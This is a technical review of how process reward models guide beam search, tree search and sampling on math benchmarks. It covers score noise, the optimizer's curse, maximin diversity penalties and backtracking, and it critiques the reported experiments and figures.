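*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) shows that beam search can fail even when it has the exact value of every prefix. That value is the prefix's chance of success under ordinary sampling, which can differ from its chance under search. Suppose prefix P succeeds once in 80 attempts, because its next step takes a rare insight and everything after that is certain. Prefix Q needs five more steps, each of which the generator gets right 40% of the time, so Q succeeds about once in 98 attempts. P therefore has the higher value. But a search that samples eight continuations per round has only a 10% chance of finding P's rare step, compared with a 92% chance of getting through all five of Q's steps.

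Sharing a beginning matters mainly on problems that the generator almost never solves. If a prefix truly leads to a correct answer half the time, 32 independent continuations of it will almost certainly include a correct one, so sharing that prefix does almost no harm. On most GSM8K problems, then, shared beginnings should do serious damage only when the verifier has chosen a bad one. A theoretical paper, *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (2026), similarly argues that a search that prunes by the generator's own probabilities can permanently discard the best path if those probabilities favour worse prefixes, and that methods that wait for complete solutions may then do better.

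Two comparisons suggest that the verifier's scores cause much of the shortfall. In the follow-up, Yu and colleagues fixed the number of finished solutions at 16 and raised the number of candidates per round from 32 to 256. Coverage fell markedly, although more candidates should help when the verifier ranks them well. Shared beginnings alone are unlikely to explain the drop, because under random selection the share of prefixes that lose all their continuations in a round would rise only from about 24% to 34%.

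The two verifiers guided the same search procedure, but search guided by the PRM trailed plain sampling by 43.8 points on Level 4, while the largest deficit with the OVM was 23.9. The PRM's scores must account for the remaining 20 points or so, either by ranking bad prefixes too highly or by favouring groups of near-identical ones.

That gap is weak evidence about PRMs in general, because this PRM was trained on Math-Shepherd's rollout labels, which Yu and colleagues acknowledge are noisy. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports a similar pattern in beam search on two sets of math problems, with Qwen3-1.7B as the generator. An OVM remained competitive, while a PRM trained on pseudo-labels did much worse, and its results varied more with the number of continuations per prefix.

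### Relying less on the scores

Yu and colleagues tried two remedies. One replaces the choice of the highest scores with a random draw in which higher-scoring candidates are more likely to survive. Candidate i, with score sᵢ, has a chance of

$$p_i=\frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}$$

of being drawn, where the temperature T controls how much the scores matter. At T = 10, which Yu and colleagues describe as close to uniform selection, a candidate that scores 1 is only about 11% more likely to be drawn than one that scores 0.

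The other remedy is to finish each candidate once with the generator and rank it by the verifier's score for the finished solution. This resembles lookahead search run to the end, and it takes even more compute. For a six-step solution, finishing every candidate requires generating about 3.5 times as many steps as generating the candidates alone.

Both remedies improved selection, but Yu and colleagues measured the gains at individual selection stages, not over complete searches. Random selection that usually works at one stage can still fail over ten. If a search keeps eight of 64 candidates at random, it has a 91% chance of keeping at least one viable prefix when 16 are viable, but only a 42% chance when four are. Random selection therefore helps most where viable prefixes are common but scored too low.

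In the follow-up, Yu and colleagues tested a form of random selection in complete searches. They trained a value model that gives a range of plausible values for each prefix, wider where the training data offered less guidance. The search repeatedly draws values from these ranges and keeps the prefix with the highest draw. On GSM8K with 16 solutions, this raised coverage from 85.8% to 90.5%, close to plain sampling's 90.8%. With one solution, it lowered coverage from 75.4% to 67.8%, because no second prefix could make up for an unlucky draw. Yu and colleagues report that the method was ineffective on MATH, where the value model was weaker.

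Uncertainty estimates can fail for the same reason as the scores. *Challenges in Inference-Time Scaling with Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search* tested a search that explores more where the verifier's scores are more uncertain. This search only matched beam search on instruction-tuned models, and on models trained by reinforcement learning against checkable answers, it got worse as compute grew. The paper suggests that search leads to text on which the uncertainty estimates are unreliable too.

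### Rare wrong answers

Best-of-N gives a cleaner test of misranking, because it discards nothing until the solutions are complete. The solutions are also independent, so if a verifier's choice is right less often than a majority vote, shared beginnings cannot be the reason. Li and colleagues made this comparison on 500 MATH problems, with 128 solutions each from Qwen2.5-3B. The Skywork PRM's choice was correct 62.2% of the time and the vote 65.4%. When the problems were split into five groups by how often the generator solved them, the PRM got 71.1% on the second-easiest group and the vote 98.8%. On the hardest group, the PRM led by 16.5 points. It also beat the vote on GSM8K overall, 87.8% to 83.2%, so whether the PRM does worse than the vote depends on the problems.

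For each problem, Li and colleagues then took the top-scoring wrong solution and counted how many samples shared its answer. On most problems, fewer than five did. They conclude that reward models overrate rare wrong answers, probably because such solutions lie outside the training data, and that larger samples contain more of them. Coverage kept rising with the number of samples, while accuracy levelled off at around 30 samples. The chosen answer also switched from right to wrong more often as samples were added, and more often under the reward models than under a vote.

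The count of rare answers is weaker evidence than it seems that reward models overrate them, because wrong answers are often rare to begin with. Suppose 40 of 128 solutions are wrong, and 10 of those share one answer while the other 30 each have a different one. If a verifier scored solutions at random, the highest-scoring wrong solution would have a rare answer 75% of the time. Showing that reward models overrate rare answers would require comparing the scores of individual solutions with rare wrong answers to the scores of individual solutions with common wrong answers.

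Weighted voting gives some indirect support, since it adds up the scores for each answer and a rare answer has few to add. In five runs on MATH with Qwen2.5-3B and the PRM, it beat best-of-N every time, by an average of 3.4 points. But adding up scores also averages out random noise, so the gain does not show that the PRM is systematically biased toward rare answers.

Rarity itself cannot raise a solution's score, because the verifier scores each solution separately, without information about how many others reached the same answer. Rare wrong solutions might share some feature of wording or layout that raises their scores, but Li and colleagues do not identify one, and Yu and colleagues do not report what the overrated prefixes have in common. Their results show misranking, which explains the PRM's losses to a majority vote and a substantial but unmeasured part of the search's lost coverage,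 though ordinary noise could produce the same pattern.

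## Why choosing the highest score selects for error

A search that keeps the highest-scoring prefix tends to keep one whose score is too high. Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse, after Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). Suppose several options are equally good and each estimate of their value is right on average. The option with the highest estimate is then the one with the largest upward error. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* puts that error at an average of about 0.85 standard deviations for three options and about 2 for 30.

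PRM-guided search makes a choice like this at every step. Joo and Klabjan calculate how likely the search is to lose every viable prefix as a result.

### A lower bound for greedy search

Their equation expresses a score as true value plus bias plus noise. The bias cannot exceed a fixed size. The noise is independent for each candidate and Gaussian (it follows the bell curve), with the same standard deviation σ throughout a round.

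The main theorem is about greedy search, which keeps one prefix per round. Suppose a round has v viable and w non-viable candidates, with at least one of each. Call a candidate's true value plus its bias its noise-free score, and let g be the gap between the highest noise-free score of a viable candidate and the lowest of a non-viable one, divided by σ. The chance that greedy search picks a non-viable prefix is then at least

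$$\max_a\;\Phi(a)^{v}\,\bigl[1-\Phi(a+g)^{w}\bigr].$$

Φ(x) is the probability that a Gaussian error is less than x standard deviations above its mean, so Φ(0) is 0.5 and Φ(1) is about 0.84.

The proof sets a threshold *a* standard deviations above the best viable candidate's noise-free score. Φ(*a*)ᵛ is the probability that all *v* viable candidates have noise below *a*, which keeps their scores under the threshold. A non-viable candidate starts up to *g* standard deviations lower, so noise above *a* + *g* is enough to put it over. The expression in brackets is the probability that at least one of the *w* non-viable candidates has that much noise. If both events happen, a non-viable prefix gets the top score. The events depend on separate noise terms, so their probabilities multiply. Every choice of *a* gives a valid lower bound, and the theorem uses the *a* that gives the highest one.

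With one viable candidate, seven non-viable ones and g = 1, the best line is close to a = 0. The viable candidate falls below this line with probability 0.5. Each non-viable candidate falls below it with probability 0.84, so all seven do with probability 0.84⁷, or 0.30, and at least one lands above it with probability 0.70. The probability that the viable candidate falls below the line while at least one non-viable candidate lands above it is therefore 0.5 × 0.70, or 0.35.

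The table gives the bound for other pools with g = 1. The last column is the exact risk in the simplest case, where all viable candidates have the same noise-free score and all non-viable candidates share a lower score.

| Viable | Non-viable | Lower bound on the risk | Exact risk in the simplest case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 35% | 61% |
| 1 | 31 | 61% | 83% |
| 2 | 30 | 43% | 69% |
| 3 | 29 | 32% | 58% |
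| 4 | 28 | 25% | 50% |

Adding 24 non-viable candidates to the first pool raises the bound from 35% to 61%. If three of the 24 added candidates are viable, the bound falls to 25%, even though the pool is just as large. The effect of enlarging the pool therefore depends on how many of the added candidates are viable.

These figures depend on the average size of the largest upward error in each group. Among seven non-viable candidates, it is about 1.35 standard deviations. The gap of 1 reduces this to 0.35, which is the average lead of the highest-scoring non-viable candidate over the lone viable one. Among 31 non-viable candidates, the largest error averages about 2.06, so the lead grows to 1.06. With four viable and 28 non-viable candidates, the largest error averages about 1.03 among the viable ones and 2.01 among the non-viable ones. The gap reduces the second figure to 1.01, so the top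 scores in the two groups are almost level on average and the risk is 50%.

A lower bound on the risk cannot show that a search has become safer, because the true risk could have risen even when the bound falls from 35% to 25%. The exact column does show an improvement, but only under its stricter assumptions. The bound can also be loose in real pools, because g is measured down to the worst non-viable candidate. One very poor candidate widens g and weakens the bound, while hardly changing the risk from the others.

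### When a larger pool helps

The table fixes the number of viable candidates, but in a real search that number depends on the generator. If each new step has a one-in-eight chance of being viable and the other assumptions of the simplest case hold, greedy search picks a viable step 13% of the time from one candidate, 32% from eight and 48% from 32. The rate rises because a larger pool has a higher top score on average and, with equal Gaussian noise on every candidate, a higher score always means better odds that the prefix is viable.

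Under these assumptions, sampling more continuations of the same prefix cannot make a greedy choice worse, however noisy the PRM is. Joo and Klabjan emphasise that each extra non-viable candidate adds another chance for an error to give such a candidate the highest score. This risk outweighs the benefit of more sampling only if the added candidates are worse than the existing ones, or if the PRM's errors are less well-behaved than equal Gaussian noise.

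In beam search, the pool of candidates can get worse even when the generator does not. Suppose a search keeps four prefixes, only one of them viable, and samples eight continuations of each. If half of the viable prefix's continuations are also viable, the next round has four viable candidates and 28 non-viable ones. The generator gets half its steps right from a viable prefix, but seven-eighths of the pool is non-viable because the search kept three non-viable prefixes.

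### Errors that equal noise leaves out

The conclusion that more candidates help also depends on very large errors being rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyzes accepting only options whose score exceeds a threshold, as that threshold rises. If the errors are independent of true value, very large ones are rare enough, and true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the accepted options grows without limit. If very large errors are common enough compared with very large true values, that average eventually falls back to the average of all options, and selecting by score is no better than choosing at random. Accuracy can therefore rise and then fall as the pool grows, even with purely random errors.

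Kwa and colleagues examined how two reward models for chat assistants scored text written by a language model, and the scores looked roughly Gaussian. They did not test PRMs. They also say the independence assumption probably fails in practice.

Independent noise can make a bad prefix win a round, but it doesn't explain why the same kind of bad text would win on problem after problem. The effect of a style that always scores well belongs to the bias term, which the theorem includes in the gap g without explaining its source. Suppose a style raised the scores of all 28 non-viable candidates in the table's last row by two standard deviations and didn't change the scores of the viable ones. The gap would fall from 1 to −1, and the lower bound would rise from 25% to 92%.

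A rarer style can also make a larger pool worse than a smaller one, as in the earlier example of one misleading step in 200. Joo and Klabjan say their Gaussian assumption is not meant to cover every verifier error, and that errors may be correlated across similar prefixes.

Rewording a prefix that contains a highly scored bad step can help distinguish noise, which is error that varies unpredictably from one text to another, from bias. The error resembles noise if the high score disappears when the same step is phrased differently, and bias is more likely if the score stays high. Scoring the same text twice does not separate the two, because a PRM normally gives it the same score both times.

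### Risk over many steps

Greedy search never goes back, so it fails if it loses the viable prefix at any step. If each step carries a 5% risk, the chance of surviving ten steps is 0.95¹⁰, or 60%, so the search fails 40% of the time. Over 30 steps, the maximum in Joo and Klabjan's experiments, it would fail 79% of the time. Their corollary multiplies the lower bounds for the individual steps in the same way, and lets each bound depend on what the search has written so far.

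They describe non-viable prefixes as more likely to get misleadingly high scores as depth increases. Their theorem shows that the total risk accumulates, but not that each later step is riskier. In fact, they assume that the noise and the limit on bias never increase from one step to the next, since a solution should be easier for a PRM to judge as it nears the answer. If the risk were 20% at the first step and halved at every later one, the total risk over ten steps would be 35%, with 28 points coming from the first two.

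The evidence on whether scores become more reliable with depth is mixed. Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, found that PRM scores tracked correctness less well when more steps remained in a solution, which supports the assumption. But they also report that reliability declined with reasoning depth, which suggests that the assumption may fail in long solutions.

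*Why Deterministic PRM Guidance Underperforms in Discrete Diffusion Reasoning* (2026) studies language models that refine a whole answer over several rounds instead of writing it from left to right. In its stored runs, keeping only the top-scoring candidate would have done more damage early than late. At the first stored stage, it would have removed every candidate that later led to a correct answer in 46% of cases, compared with 20% at the last stage.

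Small biases can also accumulate. Rohatgi and colleagues give the example of a generator that writes strings of the letters *a*, *b* and *c*, where every string without a *c* is correct. The verifier is accurate except that it slightly overrates any prefix ending in *a*. If it overrates them by 10%, a sampler that chooses letters in proportion to their scores will choose *a* 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. Over 100 letters the difference is within ordinary variation, but over 10,000 letters the sampler writes about 5,238 *a*'s instead of 5,000, an excess of nearly five standard deviations. Greedy search would choose *a* every time. All of these strings are correct, so the example shows that a stylistic preference can build up without affecting correctness.

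### Keeping more than one prefix

For a search that keeps m prefixes, Joo and Klabjan leave the factor for the viable candidates in their lower bound unchanged and replace the other factor with the chance that at least m of the w non-viable candidates cross the score threshold.

With one viable candidate, 31 non-viable ones and g = 1, keeping four prefixes instead of one lowers the bound from 61% to 39%. In the simplest case, the exact risk of losing the last viable prefix falls from 83% to 58%. A search that lost it this often would still rarely complete a long solution. The study of diffusion-style models found much smaller risks when four candidates were kept, 10% at the middle stage and 6% at the last.

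These calculations assume that the errors are independent. *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Efficient LLM Tree Search* (2026) reports that the candidates in a search are often near-duplicates. If four candidates make the same mistake in almost the same words, the PRM is likely to overrate all of them or none. Keeping four candidates in the beam then offers little more protection than keeping one, because all four can contain the same mistake.

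### How wide a given PRM can support

In March 2026, *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* used the size of the luckiest error to derive a limit on useful search width. The model has one correct candidate and n − 1 incorrect ones, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. The correct candidate's true quality is higher by Δ. The best of the incorrect candidates gains roughly σ√(2 ln(n − 1)) from noise. Setting this equal to Δ and solving for n gives the largest pool for which the correct candidate still outscores the best incorrect one on average:

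$$\hat n = 1+\exp\!\left(\frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

Beam search in the paper generates k continuations of each of k prefixes, so the pool has k² candidates and the widest useful beam is the square root of n̂, rounded down.

| Quality gap divided by noise (Δ/σ) | Largest useful pool | Widest useful beam |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 1 |
| 2 | 8.4 | 2 |
| 2.33 | 16 | 4 |
| 3 | 91 | 9 |

Because the ratio is squared inside an exponential, a modest improvement in the scorer allows a much wider search. Raising the ratio from 2 to 3 makes the limit on the pool 11 times as large.

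The paper predicts that search beyond this limit will do worse than a single sample, but the model does not support so strong a claim. When the ratio is 1, the formula allows fewer than three candidates. Yet in a pool of one correct and seven incorrect candidates, choosing the highest score finds the correct one 39% of the time, compared with 12.5% for a random choice. The limit therefore marks the point beyond which an incorrect candidate usually has the highest score, and scoring can still be better than random choice well past that point. The model also assumes exactly one correct candidate, however large the pool. As the calculation for one-in-eight viable steps shows, a wider search can keep improving when the generator adds good candidates as well as bad ones.

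The researchers tested the prediction by running beam search with two scorers on 5,975 questions from ten subjects, including mathematics, science, medicine and logic. One scorer was perplexity, which measures how predictable a text is to the generator and requires no extra training. The other was the Math-Shepherd PRM. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from a beam width of 1, where nothing is selected, to a width of 4.

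| Generator | Perplexity | PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | +0.1 | +3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | −5.4 | +6.2 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | −3.9 | +8.9 |

The contrast between the two columns is good evidence that a search's benefit depends on its scorer. The evidence that wider search lowers accuracy is weaker. Llama's accuracies under perplexity have standard errors of 1.3 and 3.4 points, so chance could account for much of its 5.4-point loss. The researchers did not measure Δ or σ. They inferred from the results that perplexity supports a width of 1 and the PRM a width of at least 4, so the results are consistent with the formula but do not test its numerical predictions. For all three generators, accuracy with the PRM was highest at width 4, the largest their budget allowed, so they did not find the width at which accuracy begins to decline.

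The paper also examines 25 questions that a single sample got right and the widest perplexity-guided search got wrong. The wrong solutions consistently scored higher than the right ones. Misranking would produce this pattern, but a search that selects for high scores will usually end with higher scores whether its answer is right or wrong. The questions that a single sample got wrong and the search got right would make a useful comparison.

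*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* offers further evidence that a larger pool helps more when the scorer is better. In a search that kept four prefixes and used Qwen3-1.7B as the generator, a PRM trained by the paper's new method beat an OVM by 4.9% on MATH problems when each prefix had 12 continuations. When the PRM was built on a 4-billion-parameter model, its advantage was greatest at the larger numbers of continuations.

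### A penalty for similar prefixes

Joo and Klabjan's remedy, maximin search, changes how the search chooses prefixes without changing the generator or the PRM. It treats the scores as uncertain and assumes that similar prefixes have similar errors, so it avoids filling the beam with near-duplicates.

The method chooses a set S of m prefixes that maximizes

$$\sum_{i\in S}s_i\;-\;B\sqrt{\sum_{i\in S}\sum_{j\in S}K_{ij}},$$

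where sᵢ is the score of prefix i and Kᵢⱼ is the similarity of prefixes i and j, from 0 for unrelated texts to 1 for identical ones. Joo and Klabjan compute similarity from the PRM's own internal representation of the two texts. B says how large the PRM's errors might be. With B = 0, the rule is ordinary beam search.

The square root measures how much the errors can add up. For two identical prefixes, all four similarity terms are 1, so the penalty is 2B. If the prefixes are unrelated, only each prefix's similarity to itself counts, and the penalty falls to √2·B, or about 1.41B. Joo and Klabjan prove that if the errors vary smoothly with similarity and B correctly limits their size, the penalty is exactly the largest possible error in the set's total score. The search therefore picks the set with the highest worst-case total, which is why it is called "maximin".

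The earlier fraction problem shows how this can save a viable prefix. In the second round, the two best continuations of B, the step with the reversed denominator, scored 0.93 and 0.92. The best continuation of the sound step A scored 0.90, and the search discarded it. Suppose the two continuations of B have a similarity of 0.9, each has a similarity of 0.3 to the continuation of A, and the error limit is 0.1.

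| Prefixes kept | Total score | Penalty | Total minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both continuations of B | 1.85 | 0.195 | 1.655 |
| The best continuation of B and the best of A | 1.83 | 0.161 | 1.669 |

Maximin search keeps one continuation of each, so it can still reach 14. If the error limit were 0.05, the penalty would be too small and the search would again keep both continuations of B.

The penalty contains no information about which prefixes are correct. If both continuations of B had been correct and the continuation of A wrong, the search would have replaced a good prefix with a bad one. It would still have kept one good prefix, which is the purpose of spreading the risk, but half of the next round's candidates would have built on a mistake.

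The method has no effect on a greedy choice, because a single prefix always has a similarity of 1 to itself, so every candidate gets the same penalty. It therefore does not reduce the risk in Joo and Klabjan's main theorem, which concerns greedy search. It also works poorly against an exploit that many dissimilar texts share. If a stock phrase raised the scores of several different wrong solutions, the search could keep all of them with little penalty.

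Setting B correctly would require the true values of the prefixes, which are not available during the search. Joo and Klabjan instead base B on how much the step scores vary within a solution, which they acknowledge is a rough guide to the PRM's instability and not an estimate of its true error. The worst-case guarantee therefore does not apply to the method as they ran it. The search also cannot try every possible set, because there are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 prefixes from 64. It builds a set by an approximate method, then swaps kept prefixes for discarded ones as long as that improves the result. The calculation added less than 0.3% to the running time with 16 candidates.

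### How much the penalty helped

Joo and Klabjan tested maximin search with two generators, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, and a 1.5-billion-parameter PRM from Skywork. The problems came from GSM8K, MATH (500 problems), and the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, a competition with 30 problems a year. Each round had 16 or 64 candidates, and the search kept a quarter of them.

Maximin search was best outright in ten of the 16 combinations of generator, benchmark and budget, and tied for best in four. The table gives accuracy on the two larger benchmarks.

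| Generator and benchmark | Candidates | Best-of-N | Beam search | Maximin search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, GSM8K | 16 | 87.3% | 87.4% | 88.9% |
| Qwen, GSM8K | 64 | 88.4% | 87.5% | 89.3% |
| Qwen, MATH | 16 | 75.2% | 72.4% | 76.8% |
| Qwen, MATH | 64 | 76.8% | 76.6% | 78.8% |
| Phi, GSM8K | 16 | 89.3% | 88.9% | 89.8% |
| Phi, GSM8K | 64 | 89.6% | 91.4% | 91.2% |
| Phi, MATH | 16 | 63.4% | 63.2% | 63.8% |
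| Phi, MATH | 64 | 65.8% | 66.4% | 70.2% |

Maximin search beat beam search in seven of the eight rows, by an average of 1.9 points over all eight. With Phi, it solved 19 more MATH problems, raising accuracy from 66.4% to 70.2%. Each accuracy has a standard error of about two points on 500 problems, so the difference in any single row could be partly due to luck, but the consistent direction suggests a real, modest benefit.

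Joo and Klabjan describe the average improvement over beam search as 17–35%. Those are relative gains, and they include the small AIME sets. With Phi and 16 candidates, accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 4.4% to 8.9%, averaged over three runs. That is a relative gain of about 100%, but an increase from only 1.3 to 2.7 problems solved out of 30. The range also does not match their results table, where the average relative gains are about 28% for Qwen and 26% for Phi with 16 candidates, and about 3% and 9% with 64. On AIME with Qwen, maximin search only equalled best-of-N in all four comparisons.

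They also added independent Gaussian noise to the PRM's scores on 100 MATH problems, with Qwen as the generator. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 lowered beam search's accuracy by 12.7% of its original level, and maximin search's by 1.4%. This shows that maximin search tolerates random errors, perhaps partly because noisier step scores automatically increase B and make the search rely more on diversity. The experiment does not test the kind of error the penalty is meant to guard against, because independent noise affects similar prefixes differently.

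A better test would give similar prefixes the same added error and count how often each method lost its last viable prefix. Joo and Klabjan do not report such counts, so the source of the accuracy gains is uncertain. They also do not compare maximin search with Hugging Face's method of splitting the search into separate subtrees, which also keeps one group of similar prefixes from crowding out the others. That comparison would help show whether the penalty's model of PRM error matters or whether any method that preserves diversity would do about as well.

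## Tree search, backtracking and sampling by score

Beam search never returns to a prefix it has dropped, so one overrated step can make it lose the right answer permanently. Tree search can return to prefixes it has set aside, and sampling methods give lower-scoring prefixes a chance of being kept. Both changes should reduce the effect of a single scoring error, but tree search still uses the verifier's scores to choose when to go back, and sampling is still more likely to keep prefixes with higher scores.

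### Best-first search

Best-first search keeps a list of every prefix that it has scored but not yet extended, and works as follows.

1. Take the prefix with the highest score on the list.
2. Sample K next steps for it from the generator.
3. Score the K longer prefixes and add them to the list.
4. Repeat until a solution is complete.

In the fraction problem, the sound first step A scored 0.91 and step B, with its reversed denominator, scored 0.88. The search extends A, then extends A's best continuation, which scores 0.90. If none of the resulting prefixes scores above 0.86, B has the highest score on the list, so the search goes back to it, finds continuations that score 0.93 and 0.92, and heads toward the wrong answer, 14/11. Best-first search keeps the continuations of A, but it returns to them, and so recovers from the scoring error, only if the scores of B's descendants fall below theirs.

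The method can also fail to finish, because whenever a good solution's score dips at a hard step, every shorter prefix with a higher score moves ahead of it in the list.

### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) judges a prefix by the complete solutions that grow from it. Each round has four phases.

1. Selection: start at the question and move down the tree, choosing one branch at each fork, until reaching a prefix with no continuations yet.
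2. Expansion: sample next steps for that prefix.
3. Rollout: let the generator finish a solution from one of them.
4. Backup: score the finished solution with the PRM, and update the average score and the visit count of every prefix along the path.

A common rule for the selection phase, known as UCT, chooses the branch i with the largest value of

$$\bar r_i+c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_i}},$$

where r̄ᵢ is the average score of the solutions finished through that branch, nᵢ is the number of visits to it, and N is the number of visits to the fork. The second term is a bonus for branches that the search has rarely tried, and the constant c sets its size.

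Suppose that after ten visits, eight solutions through B average 0.70 and two through A average 0.55. With c = 0.5, B scores 0.70 + 0.27 = 0.97 and A scores 0.55 + 0.54 = 1.09, so the search tries A next despite its lower average. With c = 0.2, B leads 0.81 to 0.76 and the search stays with B.

The bonus protects A against a few unlucky scores but offers little protection against bias. If the PRM consistently gives higher scores to solutions that end in 14/11, further visits only reinforce the wrong ranking.

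### Tree search against best-of-eight

*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* compares these methods with Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct as the generator and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B as the PRM. It uses 23 sets of mathematics problems, from simple word problems to AIME, and each set counts equally in the averages. Best-of-8 chose the solution whose last step scored highest. Beam search kept four prefixes, and best-first search and MCTS sampled eight next steps at a time.

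| Method | Mean accuracy | Tokens generated (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8 | 72.7% | 82 |
| Majority vote of 8 | 71.4% | 82 |
| Greedy search, 6 candidates per step | 71.6% | 56 |
| Greedy search, 20 candidates per step | 71.2% | 187 |
| Beam search | 71.8% | 202 |
| MCTS | 71.2% | 894 |
| Best-first search | 46.0% | 652 |

No search method beat best-of-8, although MCTS generated 11 times as many tokens. Beam search and MCTS scored lower than best-of-8, but the differences were not statistically significant, so they are only weak evidence that either method reduces accuracy. One benchmark, a set of multiple-choice science and mathematics questions called MMLU-STEM, also lowers the average for MCTS. MCTS got 31.7% of its questions right and best-of-8 got 74.0%, a gap that Cinquin and colleagues do not explain. Over the other 22 benchmarks, MCTS averages 73.0% and best-of-8 averages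 72.6%.

Best-first search did badly mostly because it reached a complete solution only 52.7% of the time. If only complete solutions can count as correct, about 87% of those it finished were right, compared with about 74% for best-of-8. But it probably finished the easier problems, so the higher figure doesn't show that it selects solutions better. A version meant to favour deeper prefixes finished 57.1% of the time, but the published formula multiplies the score by the number of levels left before the depth limit, which would favour shallow prefixes instead.

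The greedy searches give more direct evidence about the step scores. Sampling 20 candidates per step instead of six lets a greedy search choose higher-scoring steps, but it did not improve accuracy. Cinquin and colleagues also built a greedy search that adjusts how many candidates it samples. It fits a probability distribution to the scores seen so far and stops when the expected gain in the top score falls below a set threshold. If the step scores were accurate, maximizing them more carefully should have helped. The two versions reached 70.5% and 71.4%, both significantly below best-of-8.

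The generator was not the only limit, because the coverage of the eight independent solutions was 79.8%.

### How much an early score reveals

As noted earlier, PRM scores track correctness less well when more steps remain. Cinquin and colleagues measured the correlation between the scores and the correctness of the final answer, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. It was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and about 0.37 ten steps before the end. They describe this as reliability falling with reasoning depth, but the measurement counts the steps that remain, so the scores are less reliable early in a solution.

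They suspect that the PRM assigns credit to the wrong steps. But some of the decline would occur even with a perfect PRM. If every first step left the generator with a 70% chance of success, a perfect PRM would score them all 0.7, and those scores wouldn't correlate with the outcome. Separating the PRM's errors from this unavoidable uncertainty would require running many rollouts from each prefix and comparing the prefix's score with its actual success rate. Whatever the cause, early scores give a search little basis for dropping a prefix.

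MCTS may have had the best average rank among the tree searches because, in this experiment, it used the PRM only on finished solutions, where the scores are most informative.

The PRM was trained on GSM8K and MATH problems. The correlation between the last step's score and correctness averages 0.63 on those two sets and 0.47 on the other 21. Among those 21, it ranges widely, from 0.14 on the algebra set CARP to 0.70 on SVAMP, whose word problems resemble those in GSM8K.

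### Retraining the scorer and the generator

The best-known success for MCTS with a step scorer is *rStar-Math*, published in January 2025. In it, Guan, Zhang and colleagues reported that small models could match or beat OpenAI's o1 models at mathematical reasoning. Their generator writes each step as an explanation with Python code. Over four rounds, they ran tree searches on 747,000 problems with known answers, then retrained both the generator and the scorer on the results.

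rStar-Math scored individual steps without hand labelling. According to a Korean-language summary, *(논문 요약) rStar-Math*, in the first two rounds a finished solution counted as 1 if it was right and −1 if it was wrong, and each step took its value from the solutions that passed through it. In the last two rounds, the values came from a scorer trained on pairs of right and wrong solutions to prefer the right one. The survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) instead describes the training signal as the result of running the code.

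Guan and colleagues reported that accuracy on MATH rose from 58.8% to 90.0% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and from 41.4% to 86.4% for the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi3-mini. The system also solved 53.3% of AIME problems.

Repeated retraining could plausibly reduce exploitation. Each search finds solutions that the current scorer overrates, and those with wrong final answers become negative examples for training the next scorer. Joo and Klabjan similarly credit this family of methods with narrowing the mismatch between the text a search produces and the text the scorer can score accurately, but they object that these methods need extra training and, in some cases, the correct answers. The correction also works only on features that lead to wrong answers, so padding after a correct answer would keep its good label through every round.

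On MATH, however, the scores with and without retraining are close. Cinquin and colleagues reached 89.1% using MCTS with a generator and PRM that they never retrained, while rStar-Math reached 90.0%, although the two may have used different test problems. rStar-Math's large gain, from 58.8% to 90.0%, is measured from a version of the model without instruction training. The instruction-trained version scored 87.0% with a majority vote of eight and no search. Most of the gain could therefore come from a better generator.

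The gap is larger on AIME 2024, where MCTS without retraining solved 26.7% of the problems, about half of rStar-Math's rate. Retraining may explain the difference, but so may a larger search or the Python code, which lets the system discard steps that don't run. Running best-of-N and tree search with the same retrained policy and reward model, and the same number of tokens, would show how much the tree search itself contributes.

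### When sampling finds better solutions

The methods so far all try to maximize a score. This can fail even when the scores are exact, as in the earlier example of prefixes P and Q. Rohatgi and colleagues show that sampling by exact scores can find better solutions than beam search, because a prefix with a low average value may still lead to the best solution.

In one of their examples, with the length set at 20, the generator builds a string of binary digits by coin flips. If the first digit is 1, the string earns a reward of 1/512. If the first digit is 0, the string earns 1 when its last ten digits are all 0, and nothing otherwise. The average reward is therefore 1/512 after a first digit of 1 and 1/1,024 after a 0. If beam search scores prefixes by their exact average reward and keeps 512 or fewer, it drops every string that begins with 0, so its final reward is 1/512.

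A sampler that chooses each digit with probability proportional to the value assigned to it starts with 0 a third of the time. It then uses the exact values to choose the ten final zeros. Its average reward is at least 1/3, about 170 times what beam search gets. Rohatgi and colleagues note that beam search does better on other problems, so neither method is best in general.

### Random backtracking

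Sampling in proportion to scores lets small errors build up, as in the earlier example of the verifier that slightly overrates one letter. The remedy that Rohatgi and colleagues propose, VGB, adds a random step backward. At each move, the algorithm compares two kinds of weight:

- for each possible next step, the generator's probability of writing it, multiplied by the verifier's score for the longer prefix;
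- for deleting the last step, the verifier's score for the current prefix.

It then draws one of these moves at random in proportion to the weights. (It also stays where it is half the time, which the proof requires.)

Suppose a prefix has a 0.4 chance of success. Half the time the generator writes a sound next step, which raises the chance to 0.8, and half the time it writes a fatal one, which lowers it to 0. With accurate scores, the total weight for adding a step is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and the weight for deleting the last one is also 0.4, so the algorithm is equally likely to do either. If the verifier wrongly scores the prefix at 0.8, the weight for deleting doubles and the algorithm deletes the last step two times in three.

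The inflated score also makes the algorithm enter that prefix more often. In the long run the two effects cancel exactly, so errors in the scores of partial solutions change how long the algorithm takes, but not which complete solutions it favours.

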